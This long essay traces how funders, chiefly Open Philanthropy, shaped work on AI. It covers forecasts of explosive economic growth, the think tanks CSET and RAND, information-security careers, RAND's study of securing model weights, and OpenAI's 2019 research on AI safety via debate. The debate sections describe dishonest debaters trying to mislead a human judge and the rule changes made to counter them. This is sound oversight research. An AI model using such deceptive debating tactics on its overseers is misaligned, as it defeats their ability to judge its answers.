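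In practice the limit is less rigid, because people can buy more of what has become cheap, but they do so only up to a point. Farming in rich countries has become enormously productive, but people want only so much food, so food prices and farming's share of the economy have fallen. Spending moves to whatever is still hard to produce, and the sectors where productivity grows slowly come to determine overall growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones built it into a model of AI and growth in which a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually limits growth across the whole economy.

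Davidson accepted that AI could automate most work without causing explosive growth, but he gave several reasons why growth might still be explosive. Machines might eventually learn every task, or firms might reorganise their work to avoid the tasks that machines can't learn. Growth could also be explosive for a while before those tasks began to limit it. Some people may always want a human carer or priest, but Davidson doubted that this preference could hold back growth everywhere, because a group without it would outgrow the others. Machines could also make military spending far more productive, and he doubted that countries would let that spending shrink to almost nothing.

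### What Benjamin Jones said

Eight reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their comments. Three academic economists, Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl, read the final version of the report. Others, such as Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell, read earlier drafts. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Jones praised the report's clarity and balance. He declined to give a probability but called 30% growth "very unlikely".

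Jones first criticized Davidson's argument from history, which was that growth had already increased tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. He pointed out that this ratio depends on a starting figure that nobody knows well. If growth in the distant past was 0.03%, it has increased a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase is infinite. The historical record supports an increase of about three percentage points, far less than 30.

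Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He agreed, though, that he should rely less on the ratio. Jones was right about the arithmetic, and the 1600 example shows only that unprecedented growth has happened before.

Jones then asked what 30% growth would involve. He estimated that people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation. To go from airplanes to something a thousand times more productive, countries would have to replace most of their equipment and infrastructure within a few years. Airlines and pilots would try to stop this, and so would doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions in their own fields. Most of the world's people live in countries that haven't managed to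 adopt existing technology.

In reply, Davidson suggested that much of the growth could come from other people catching up with the living standards of the rich. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people spent more than $1 million. If AI let everyone live as those people do, output would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI could also work as a doctor, lawyer or therapist without much new infrastructure, with a qualified person approving the results where the law required it.

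Jones thought this changed the subject. He argued that poor countries are poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he had seen no argument that AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that skills also matter, since skilled people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there.

Jones expected legal and medical advice to shrink as a share of the economy as it became cheaper, just as farming did. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming has fallen from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. Self-driving cars would save the driver's time, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster. Someone would have to invent a quicker way to travel, and invention has its own bottlenecks. For example, an AI that needed a larger particle collider to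 test a theory would have to wait for people to build one.

He also saw no sign in 2021 that machine learning was close to taking over general mental work. Progress since then has weakened that point, but the argument about slow experiments does not depend on it.

Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much partial automation would raise income. Jones had calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per head would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated a fourfold increase. The difference probably comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Davidson used a value of two-thirds, which he understood to be standard. The same formula gives Jones's result if the value is about 0.37, which makes each task much harder to do without. On either calculation, automating half of all tasks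 would fall well short of producing a decade of explosive growth, since at 30% growth a year even a fourfold increase would take little more than five years.

Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement by the end. Jones said that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible to him than sustained growth at that rate. Davidson agreed that longer periods were less plausible and that political resistance could delay such growth significantly. But he did not think resistance could delay it forever, because a region that let AI automate its economy would outgrow the rest.

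### Korinek's objection to the question

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, questioned whether Open Philanthropy was measuring the right thing. He pointed out that gross product counts what people consume and invest. He imagined two islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil to the AIs in exchange for marvellous services, but those services are a small part of what humans buy, and oil keeps getting more expensive. Output nearly doubles every year on the AI island but rises modestly on the human island.

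Korinek considered this one of the most likely ways for advanced AI to develop. If he is right, Cotra's definition has a serious flaw, because AI could transform the world while official growth figures stayed ordinary. An economist's view that 30% growth was impossible would then be weak evidence about when transformative AI might come. Davidson told Jones he wanted to emphasize the distinction between human and AI output more in future, but the published report kept 30% growth of world product as its test.

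Korinek had more success with the explanation. The draft he saw focused on whether labour could grow along with output. He suggested asking more generally which inputs an economy can accumulate, and whether doubling all of them more than doubles output. Davidson liked the suggestion and rewrote the report accordingly.

### Estimates and priorities

Davidson's headline conclusion was that explosive growth this century had a probability of more than 10%. His central estimate was about 30%, although he said that on another day it might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He reached it in three steps:

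1. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job a person can do remotely.
2. If so, he gave an 80% chance that this would tend to produce explosive growth.
3. He gave a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.

Multiplied together, these come to 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%.

The third figure is the closest to Jones's objection and the one Davidson had studied least. He wrote that he had done very little research on it. If the chance of escaping a bottleneck were 25% instead of 75%, the product would fall from 27% to 9%. Jones reviewed the final version, too late to affect the published figure, and nothing in their exchange suggests that Davidson revised it afterwards.

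The first figure came mostly from inside Open Philanthropy. Davidson gave 70% of the weight to Cotra's method, though he was closer to its cautious estimate than to its best guess. His 30% is therefore not independent support for the forecast he was checking. He used the economics to judge that such AI, if it came, would have about a 60% chance of causing explosive growth. That was enough to answer his original question, and he concluded that economics gave no strong reason to reject Cotra's forecast.

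Davidson does not seem to have written the report to give Open Philanthropy the answer it wanted. A reader who discussed it in a forum thread, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, found him more sceptical than most people at Open Philanthropy. In earlier work, Davidson had put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 20%, far below Cotra's 80%.

There is little sign that the report or its reviews changed what Open Philanthropy funded. Davidson wrote that the research informed decisions about how much priority to give to AI risk. A finding that explosive growth was impossible might have led Open Philanthropy to lower that priority, but the actual finding gave it no reason to do anything new. Open Philanthropy later expanded its work on global catastrophic risks, but *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) linked that decision to its "chaotic macro environment"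 over the previous two years.

### The question moves to Epoch AI

Davidson had suggested further research on how likely a bottleneck was to prevent explosive growth. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, examined that question, among others, in the review that Open Philanthropy supported. Jones's criticism may have led Open Philanthropy to fund the work, but the overlap in subject isn't enough to show that it did.

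Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections and put the odds of its happening this century at "about even". They complain that many of the objections have not been quantified. Showing that a shortage of land or energy would stop growth at 10% a year rather than 50% is much harder than predicting the shortage. They treat regulation as a serious obstacle, but governments would probably have to cooperate worldwide to hold growth down for long, even as the cost of training AI systems kept falling.

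They also make Davidson sound more sceptical than he was. They describe his 30% as the probability of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but that figure already allows for the chance that it won't. His estimate assuming it does arrive is 60%. Their review is also not fully independent of his report, because they thank Davidson, Korinek and the researcher Carl Shulman for feedback, and Korinek and Shulman had also reviewed drafts of the report.

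Epoch AI then built GATE, a model that combines the engineering of AI with a standard model of the economy. Andrei Potlogea, an economics lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, and Epoch's Anson Ho explained its results in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. They had expected Baumol effects to constrain growth much more.

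The model reaches these rates partly because it assumes an investment boom. In the model, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The model also gives growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They tried to make it more realistic by adding three obstacles: companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

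Neither version is a reliable forecast. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investment is so far below the model's, and they acknowledge that investors may be seeing something the model leaves out. The model doesn't explicitly include robotics or the time businesses take to adopt new technology. It also omits general productivity improvements, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident in either direction.

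Many economists remain unconvinced. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add a total of less than 2% to American output over ten years. His forecast conflicts with GATE, in which growth surges within the first five years. It doesn't directly contradict Davidson, whose claim was about AI that can replace nearly all workers at some point before 2100. Potlogea and Ho say that confident sceptics dominate the economics profession, and find the sceptics' position very hard to rationalise.

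The disagreement is partly about which history is relevant. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic debating Besiroglu points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Besiroglu answers that growth could rise substantially if AI can replace human labour. Those earlier technologies mostly made workers more productive and still needed them. Someone who expects AI to do the same has good reason to expect growth to stay near 2%.

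### Economists who wrote before the funder asked

Davidson could write his report in 2021 because economists had already done much of the work, which is the best evidence against the agenda-first account. In 2001, years before Open Philanthropy existed, the economist Robin Hanson published a growth model in which businesses at first use expensive AI only for the tasks where it has the greatest advantage over people, and later use it for most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that growth in this model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%.

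In a paper first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus of Yale proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading the economy towards explosive growth. In American data up to 2014, five suggested that it was not. The other two suggested that it was, but too slowly for explosive growth to arrive before about 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040. The 2017 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones presented a model in which AI could speed up growth without limit, and also gave the main reason to think it wouldn't. Benjamin Jones had thus published on the question four years before Open Philanthropy approached him.

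The funder therefore can't take credit for getting economists interested in AI and growth. A narrower version of the agenda-first account holds up better, in which Open Philanthropy turned a broad academic question into a specific one, whether growth would exceed 30% a year before 2100. It did so because it had a definition to check and had to decide how to divide its money. Erdil and Besiroglu adopted the same threshold, and Potlogea and Ho still used it in 2025. The funder supplied this threshold and the reason for caring about it, though the models came from economists. ChatGPT's release can't have prompted Davidson's report, which came out 17 months earlier, but it may have added to the interest in the later work.

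Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models eight months before Davidson's report appeared, and Davidson drew on a draft of their work. The survey may still owe something to Open Philanthropy's agenda. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published it, and its title uses the term that Karnofsky had defined for Open Philanthropy in 2016. It explained basic economic concepts for technical readers from other fields. In October 2023 the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers most American economists follow, issued a new version, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and economists had plenty of reasons of their own to read the survey.

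## Security specialists: CSET, RAND and information security

AI funders wanted both national-security analysts, who advise governments on threats from other states and from new weapons, and information-security engineers, who keep intruders out of computer systems. Open Philanthropy paid for a new research centre that hired analysts. It tried to hire an engineer itself and failed, and two of its staff then urged people already worried about global catastrophes to become information-security engineers.

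### A think tank for Washington

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant that February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. He had also investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, two years after his study of how philanthropists grow young fields.

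The subject was already familiar to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had raised the effect of advanced AI on relations between states in 2015, and Karnofsky had wanted institutions with policy expertise to study AI risk in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, adds a more specific worry that defence and foreign policy officials often equate being ahead in technology with being safe. It argues that a country that is ahead can still have an accident, and that a race to get ahead can make accidents more likely or tempt a government to strike first. The argument came from a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about the report.

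The funder expected governments to act on AI more often and wanted them to have good advice when they did. It left the research questions to CSET, which, according to its *Funding Policy*, gets them partly from policymakers and partly from its own staff. A smaller grant, $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation in November 2019, was closer to a commission because it was for a specific programme on AI and cybersecurity. The foundation's *Georgetown University* lists the programme's topics, which include AI in cyberattacks, AI in defence against them, and the risk of accidents, though CSET may have proposed those topics itself.

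Open Philanthropy also worried that so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to the subject. The case for the grant also depended heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left.

### Insiders in charge, outsiders on the staff

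Matheny is hard to classify as either an outsider or a credentialed insider. He had directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on a national AI commission created by Congress. But in 2007 he had published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction, which estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing a huge asteroid impact. He had also worked for years in global health. Open Philanthropy considered him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and thought he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

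Matheny is better described as a credentialed insider, though someone who looked only for earlier publications about AI risk might class him as an outsider, because the article's worked example was asteroids. He had earned his credentials by running a government agency, and Open Philanthropy valued him because he had them and also shared its concerns. His appointment is therefore weak evidence that the security profession had begun to worry about AI.

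The grant page names seven other members of the founding team. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, was an insider who had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy. Tessa Baker, a former consultant, ran operations. The remaining five look like outsiders:

- William Hannas had been a China science and technology analyst at the CIA.
- Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces.
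- Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon.
- Ben Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states.
- Dewey Murdick had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security.

Excluding operations staff, five of the seven people were outsiders, though the two insiders held the posts that set CSET's direction. The true number of outsiders could be lower, since short biographies can leave out earlier involvement.

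The outsiders brought their own subjects. Hannas still studies how China acquires foreign technology, and testified to a Senate committee about it in 2025. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts and a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Open Philanthropy founded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological superiority, but CSET now helps them maintain that superiority. This was a likely result of letting policymakers suggest the questions. CSET also does work closer to the funder's original concern, such as a 2025 workshop on AI systems that automate AI research.

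The newcomers and their government readers therefore shaped what CSET studied, but it is much less clear that they changed what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. When Open Philanthropy later explained its funding for RAND, Matheny's next employer, it cited his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. That record was a reason to trust him with more money, but it does not by itself show that the funder had new questions.

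### From CSET to RAND

Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, and Murdick, one of the apparent outsiders, took over as head of CSET. Open Philanthropy had worried about Matheny's departure but continued its support. It had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it recommended $38.92 million more over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The new money brought CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. When CSET announced the increase, it had over 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports.

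After leaving the White House in June 2022, Matheny became president of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, which Matheny put into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million for that October. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million for April 2024 and another $2.5 million for May 2025, part of which went to a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists a further $6 million, and Open Philanthropy also reports a $14 million gift for biosecurity. These six gifts total $41 million, and RAND received at least one more,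 in July 2024.

Open Philanthropy left Matheny free to decide how to spend each of them. This makes the four-date test hard to apply, because a funder that trusts a director to choose the questions has less reason to write them down. The agenda-first account could still be right, since Open Philanthropy chose someone whose priorities it knew. But the public documents can't show whether a particular RAND study began with the funder, Matheny or the researcher.

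The Audacious Project, which pools donors' money, also raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint programme between RAND and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

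### Politico and the funded advisers

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, part of a series on groups connected to AI safety and effective altruism. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that he said the funder had "effectively created in 2022". Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

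Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to speculative dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation and threats to privacy and copyright. She also thought that licences for advanced AI, which some people in the network favoured, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI its $30 million grant. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

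Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the funder took no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. He said that it also supported many people who did not share its concern about catastrophe, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research.

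These replies are a better answer to the charge that the funder gave instructions than to the charge that it chose people who already agreed with it. Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so the selection may have been mild. This selection began before ChatGPT, although demand for AI advice in Congress grew afterwards. Both critics and supporters of the network told Bordelon that Washington had too few staff who understood technology.

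Bordelon found that on 19 April 2023 the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed colleagues in other policy groups a proposal to license advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already received it. Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to Matheny's RAND that same month, so the gift could hardly have paid for the work. Bordelon calls Alstott a well-known effective altruist, and Alstott had served in the White House with Matheny. Open Philanthropy was more likely supporting people who already held such views than changing their minds.

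Matheny had also recruited from CSET while in government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Of the five outsiders at CSET, Buchanan seems the most likely to have changed an agenda, in his case the government's.

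### An appeal to change profession

Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information-security expert in February 2018. It wanted someone to help its grantees protect sensitive work and to build a group of security specialists who cared about catastrophic risk. It had still not hired anyone by 20 June 2019, when two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, explained the failure on a forum for effective altruists and suggested another way to fill the gap.

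In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) were concerned about theft. If a state or another attacker steals a leading company's AI, the first organisation to use a very powerful system may be careless or malicious. The risk of theft also weakens the incentive to be careful. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend some of that year testing its system, but its managers may not want to if they think a thief could wipe out the lead in the meantime. In biosecurity, a researcher's list of the weak points in a country's defences could help an attacker.

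Ordinary recruitment had failed partly because good security experts could choose between jobs that paid six or seven figures and involved large teams, and a foundation could not offer them the same prestige. Open Philanthropy was also wary of giving a stranger access to its grantees' secrets, and feared that grantees would feel pressured to accept whomever it hired. Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore appealed to people who already wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. They suggested that those with a technical background consider training at a company such as Google, or perhaps in an intelligence agency, before moving to an organisation that worked on those risks.

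After failing to recruit an outsider, the funder's staff proposed that people already in the AI risk field gain security credentials, the reverse of the approach behind the CSET grant. They thought such people might do the job better because they would think harder about attacks by states and problems peculiar to advanced AI. The plan was practical because few people were needed. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that there was work for about 3 to 15 people at the time, and thought it more likely than not that there would be work for over 25 within ten years.

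One reader doubted that outsiders were so hard to find. He had hired security consultants several times and found it no harder than other hiring, though they might charge over $200 an hour. The reply was that the main roles needed someone who could work out unfamiliar threats, including attacks by a state on a chosen target, a rarer skill than knowing how to encrypt a server. That answer is reasonable, but it rests on one funder's failed attempt to fill an unusual job.

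The immediate support was modest. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, collected the names of those interested and offered to put them in touch with employers. At least one reader acted on the post and reported getting a six-month placement in security engineering at Google. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, by then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, presented *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* as a follow-up to the post. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours published *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, which refers readers back to the 2019 post.

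Interest eventually grew so much that a mentor who advised effective altruists on technical careers wrote *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, which warned against an oversupply of security specialists. It is uncertain how much of this interest came from the appeal. 80,000 Hours made security a priority only almost four years later, after ChatGPT had appeared. Zabel and Muehlhauser also said that, as far as they knew, people who had studied the strategy and alignment of advanced AI for several years commonly shared their view of the threat, so the concern probably predated their post.

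### RAND's report on model weights

RAND (2024) devoted a full-length report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, to how a company could prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies these weights can run the model without the company's restrictions and without paying to train it. The report sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

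Its lead author, Sella Nevo, had previously worked on flood forecasting and directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. The co-authors were Alstott, three others at RAND, and Dan Lahav, who now heads the security company Irregular. The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six government security personnel. The report thus partly let outsiders contribute what they knew without joining the field. Karnofsky, Matheny and Heim are among those thanked for reviewing or advising on it.

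RAND says only that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for its study of model weights. A different report from the same centre names Open Philanthropy among its donors, and adds that RAND started that research independently and that donors had no influence over the findings. Open Philanthropy may well have helped pay for the model weights study too, but the funding note doesn't establish that it did, much less that it asked for the study.

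| Date to establish | CSET | Information-security appeal | RAND's model-weights report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer writes the question down | 2016, as a general wish for policy expertise | June 2019 | No published commission; the 2019 appeal describes the same threat |
| Payer offers money or a job | January 2019 | February 2018, when the search began | Gifts to RAND from April 2023; their link to the report is undisclosed |
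| First output | 2020 at the latest, with a paper on AI chips | First career move reported in replies to the post | Interim version in 2023 |
| Payer's agenda changes as a result | Not established | Not established | Not established |

For the appeal, the job offer came before the published question. The funder evidently knew what it wanted by early 2018 and described it publicly only when it couldn't find anyone. For the report, the order of events fits the agenda-first account, because the 2019 post came four years before the interim version and some of the same people were involved in both subjects. But other events could have prompted RAND to take up the problem. The report cites the leak of one leading model, and arguably a second, and the security commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023.

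The final report has influenced companies' own rules. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses the report's security levels to state how closely the company should guard models with particular dangerous abilities. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), deals with the theft of techniques and know-how, which the 2024 study had set aside as harder to protect. A spy can sometimes pick these up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Nevo co-wrote both studies, so the second probably grew out of the first. It is unclear whether a funder's priorities changed along with RAND's focus.

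### Who pays in 2026

CSET expected its Open Philanthropy money to last through 2025. Its list of donors for that year includes Google.org and the investor Craig Falls, who each gave $1 million or more, but not Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. A grant awarded in 2021 would not count as a new gift in 2025, so the omission does not necessarily indicate a quarrel. CSET had once depended almost entirely on one funder, but it was now raising money from technology companies and other foundations. Nvidia was among the smaller donors, as was Danzig, whose argument had helped to justify the original grant. Toner, who spent time in Beijing between working at Open Philanthropy and joining CSET, has led the center as interim executive director since September 2025.

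Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026. RAND's *Canary* presents the joint programme with METR as a way to assess dangerous capabilities before companies release their models. Moskovitz has moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

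## OpenAI's 2019 call for social scientists

In February 2019, the same month Open Philanthropy announced CSET, OpenAI invited social scientists to apply for jobs in AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher at the company, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher there, explained why in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They described a method of training AI, identified the part they couldn't test themselves, sketched an experiment and listed the disciplines that could run it. The request was explicit enough to compare with the results.

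### A training method that needs good judges

AI companies train their systems partly by asking people which of two answers is better. This stops working when the answers become too complicated for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting around this by having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which side gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing this game against each other, and they are rewarded only for winning. Paul Christiano was another OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy before joining the company.

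Irving and Askell give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the judge picks Bali. The judge has not compared flights, climates or prices, but the first system was trying to win and would presumably have raised a better objection if it had one.

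Debate could save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an argument rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has more than a million claims, but a debate follows a single path down, so the judge considers only about 20 points of disagreement. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, even if the computation would take astronomically long.

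Debate depends on the judge tending to favour true answers. Irving and Askell expected it to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. The systems would learn to expose prejudices if judges gave them up once a debater exposed them, but to confirm them if judges enjoyed hearing them confirmed. They guessed that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, but they did not know which side most people were on.

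"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" cites Condorcet's jury theorem to show that using several judges could help or hurt in the same way. If 11 people judge independently, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

### Debates between people

AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed studying a machine learning question through a social science experiment, with people as both the debaters and the judge. One debater would defend the correct answer and the other a false one, and the experimenters would measure how often the judge sided with the honest debater.

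They had already built a simple version, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters mark parts of the picture with rectangles, and at the end each may reveal one pixel, which is the only evidence that can't be a lie. In one game, the honest player points to a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest player answers that a cat's head would then be visible beside it, where there is only brick. The liar claims that the animal is behind the bricks but can't explain why no edge is visible there, and resigns.

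The honest player won most of these informal games, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result. A judge could catch a human liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly, but an AI might find it easy. Experts who are used to telling the truth may also be bad at lying, so honesty could still lose in debates between AIs even if it won in human ones. A useful experiment needed skilled liars, plausible false answers, and judges who knew less than the debaters but could check some of the facts.

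Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts. In one, OpenAI staff argued over how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic problem, and each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. All the judges correctly identified the honest debater. In an earlier debate, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell then allowed the judge to ask questions.

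"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed studying how well untrained people judge debates, whether training helps, and whether people who judge well in one subject also do so in others. The hope was to find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

Researchers could also adapt existing experiments. In one, economists had sent employers about 5,000 CVs and found that whether the name sounded white or African American affected the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to such a decision. An argument against a candidate that relied on the name might sound so obviously racist that some judges would stop discriminating.

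### Who was asked and who did the work

OpenAI wanted people with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics, and in designing rigorous experiments. Irving and Askell thought the relevant fields included experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law. Applicants did not need a background in machine learning. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, linked to an advertisement for full-time researchers.

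Some social scientists had already given advice. Several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by the judge and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the political scientist Margaret Levi, and Federica Carugati. The group kept meeting afterwards. Irving and Askell also consulted Tetlock and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, among others. These conversations may have improved the proposed experiments, but OpenAI's researchers had already published the debate method, including its use of a human judge, in May 2018.

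Ought, an AI safety organisation, was running similar experiments with people before OpenAI advertised for social scientists to do so. It had teams break hard questions into easier ones to imitate a related training method. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had trained in cognitive science, and Stanford CoCoLab, Noah Goodman's laboratory for the study of computation and cognition, lists him as a former member.

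A team at OpenAI began the debate experiments in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists four main researchers. Irving and Christiano had helped invent the method, and Beth Barnes had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. The fourth, Long Ouyang, came from the same Stanford laboratory as Stuhlmüller. He is the only one who clearly fits the call, but it is uncertain whether he answered the advertisement.

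Ouyang had also worked on AI safety before. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Long Ouyang* (2016), he had received $99,750 from the Future of Life Institute's first grants competition for a project on computers that take instructions too literally. Such a program might return just "a" when asked for a word beginning with "a". Ouyang wanted to use research on how people infer one another's intentions to prevent such mistakes, which he saw as a safety problem. By 2019 he was therefore a credentialed insider, although the grant may have helped to make him one.

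### What the debates found

At first the team planned something like a psychology experiment. Debaters would exchange short messages, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare these workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and of people who had read a single explanation that might be right or wrong.

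The team gave up this plan within months. They worried that the online workers would rush, but even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably get the right answer. The team's new target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They then worked mostly among themselves, looking for ways a liar could win, changing the rules and trying again.

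Barnes's work was closer to debugging software than to the careful experiments described in the call. She told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing.

Many of the debates were about physics puzzles. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. In a similar puzzle about icebergs, a dishonest debater could confuse the judge by using "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with its air bubble.

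The researchers found rules that dealt with several such tactics.

| What a dishonest debater could do | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and draw attention away from a weak point | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
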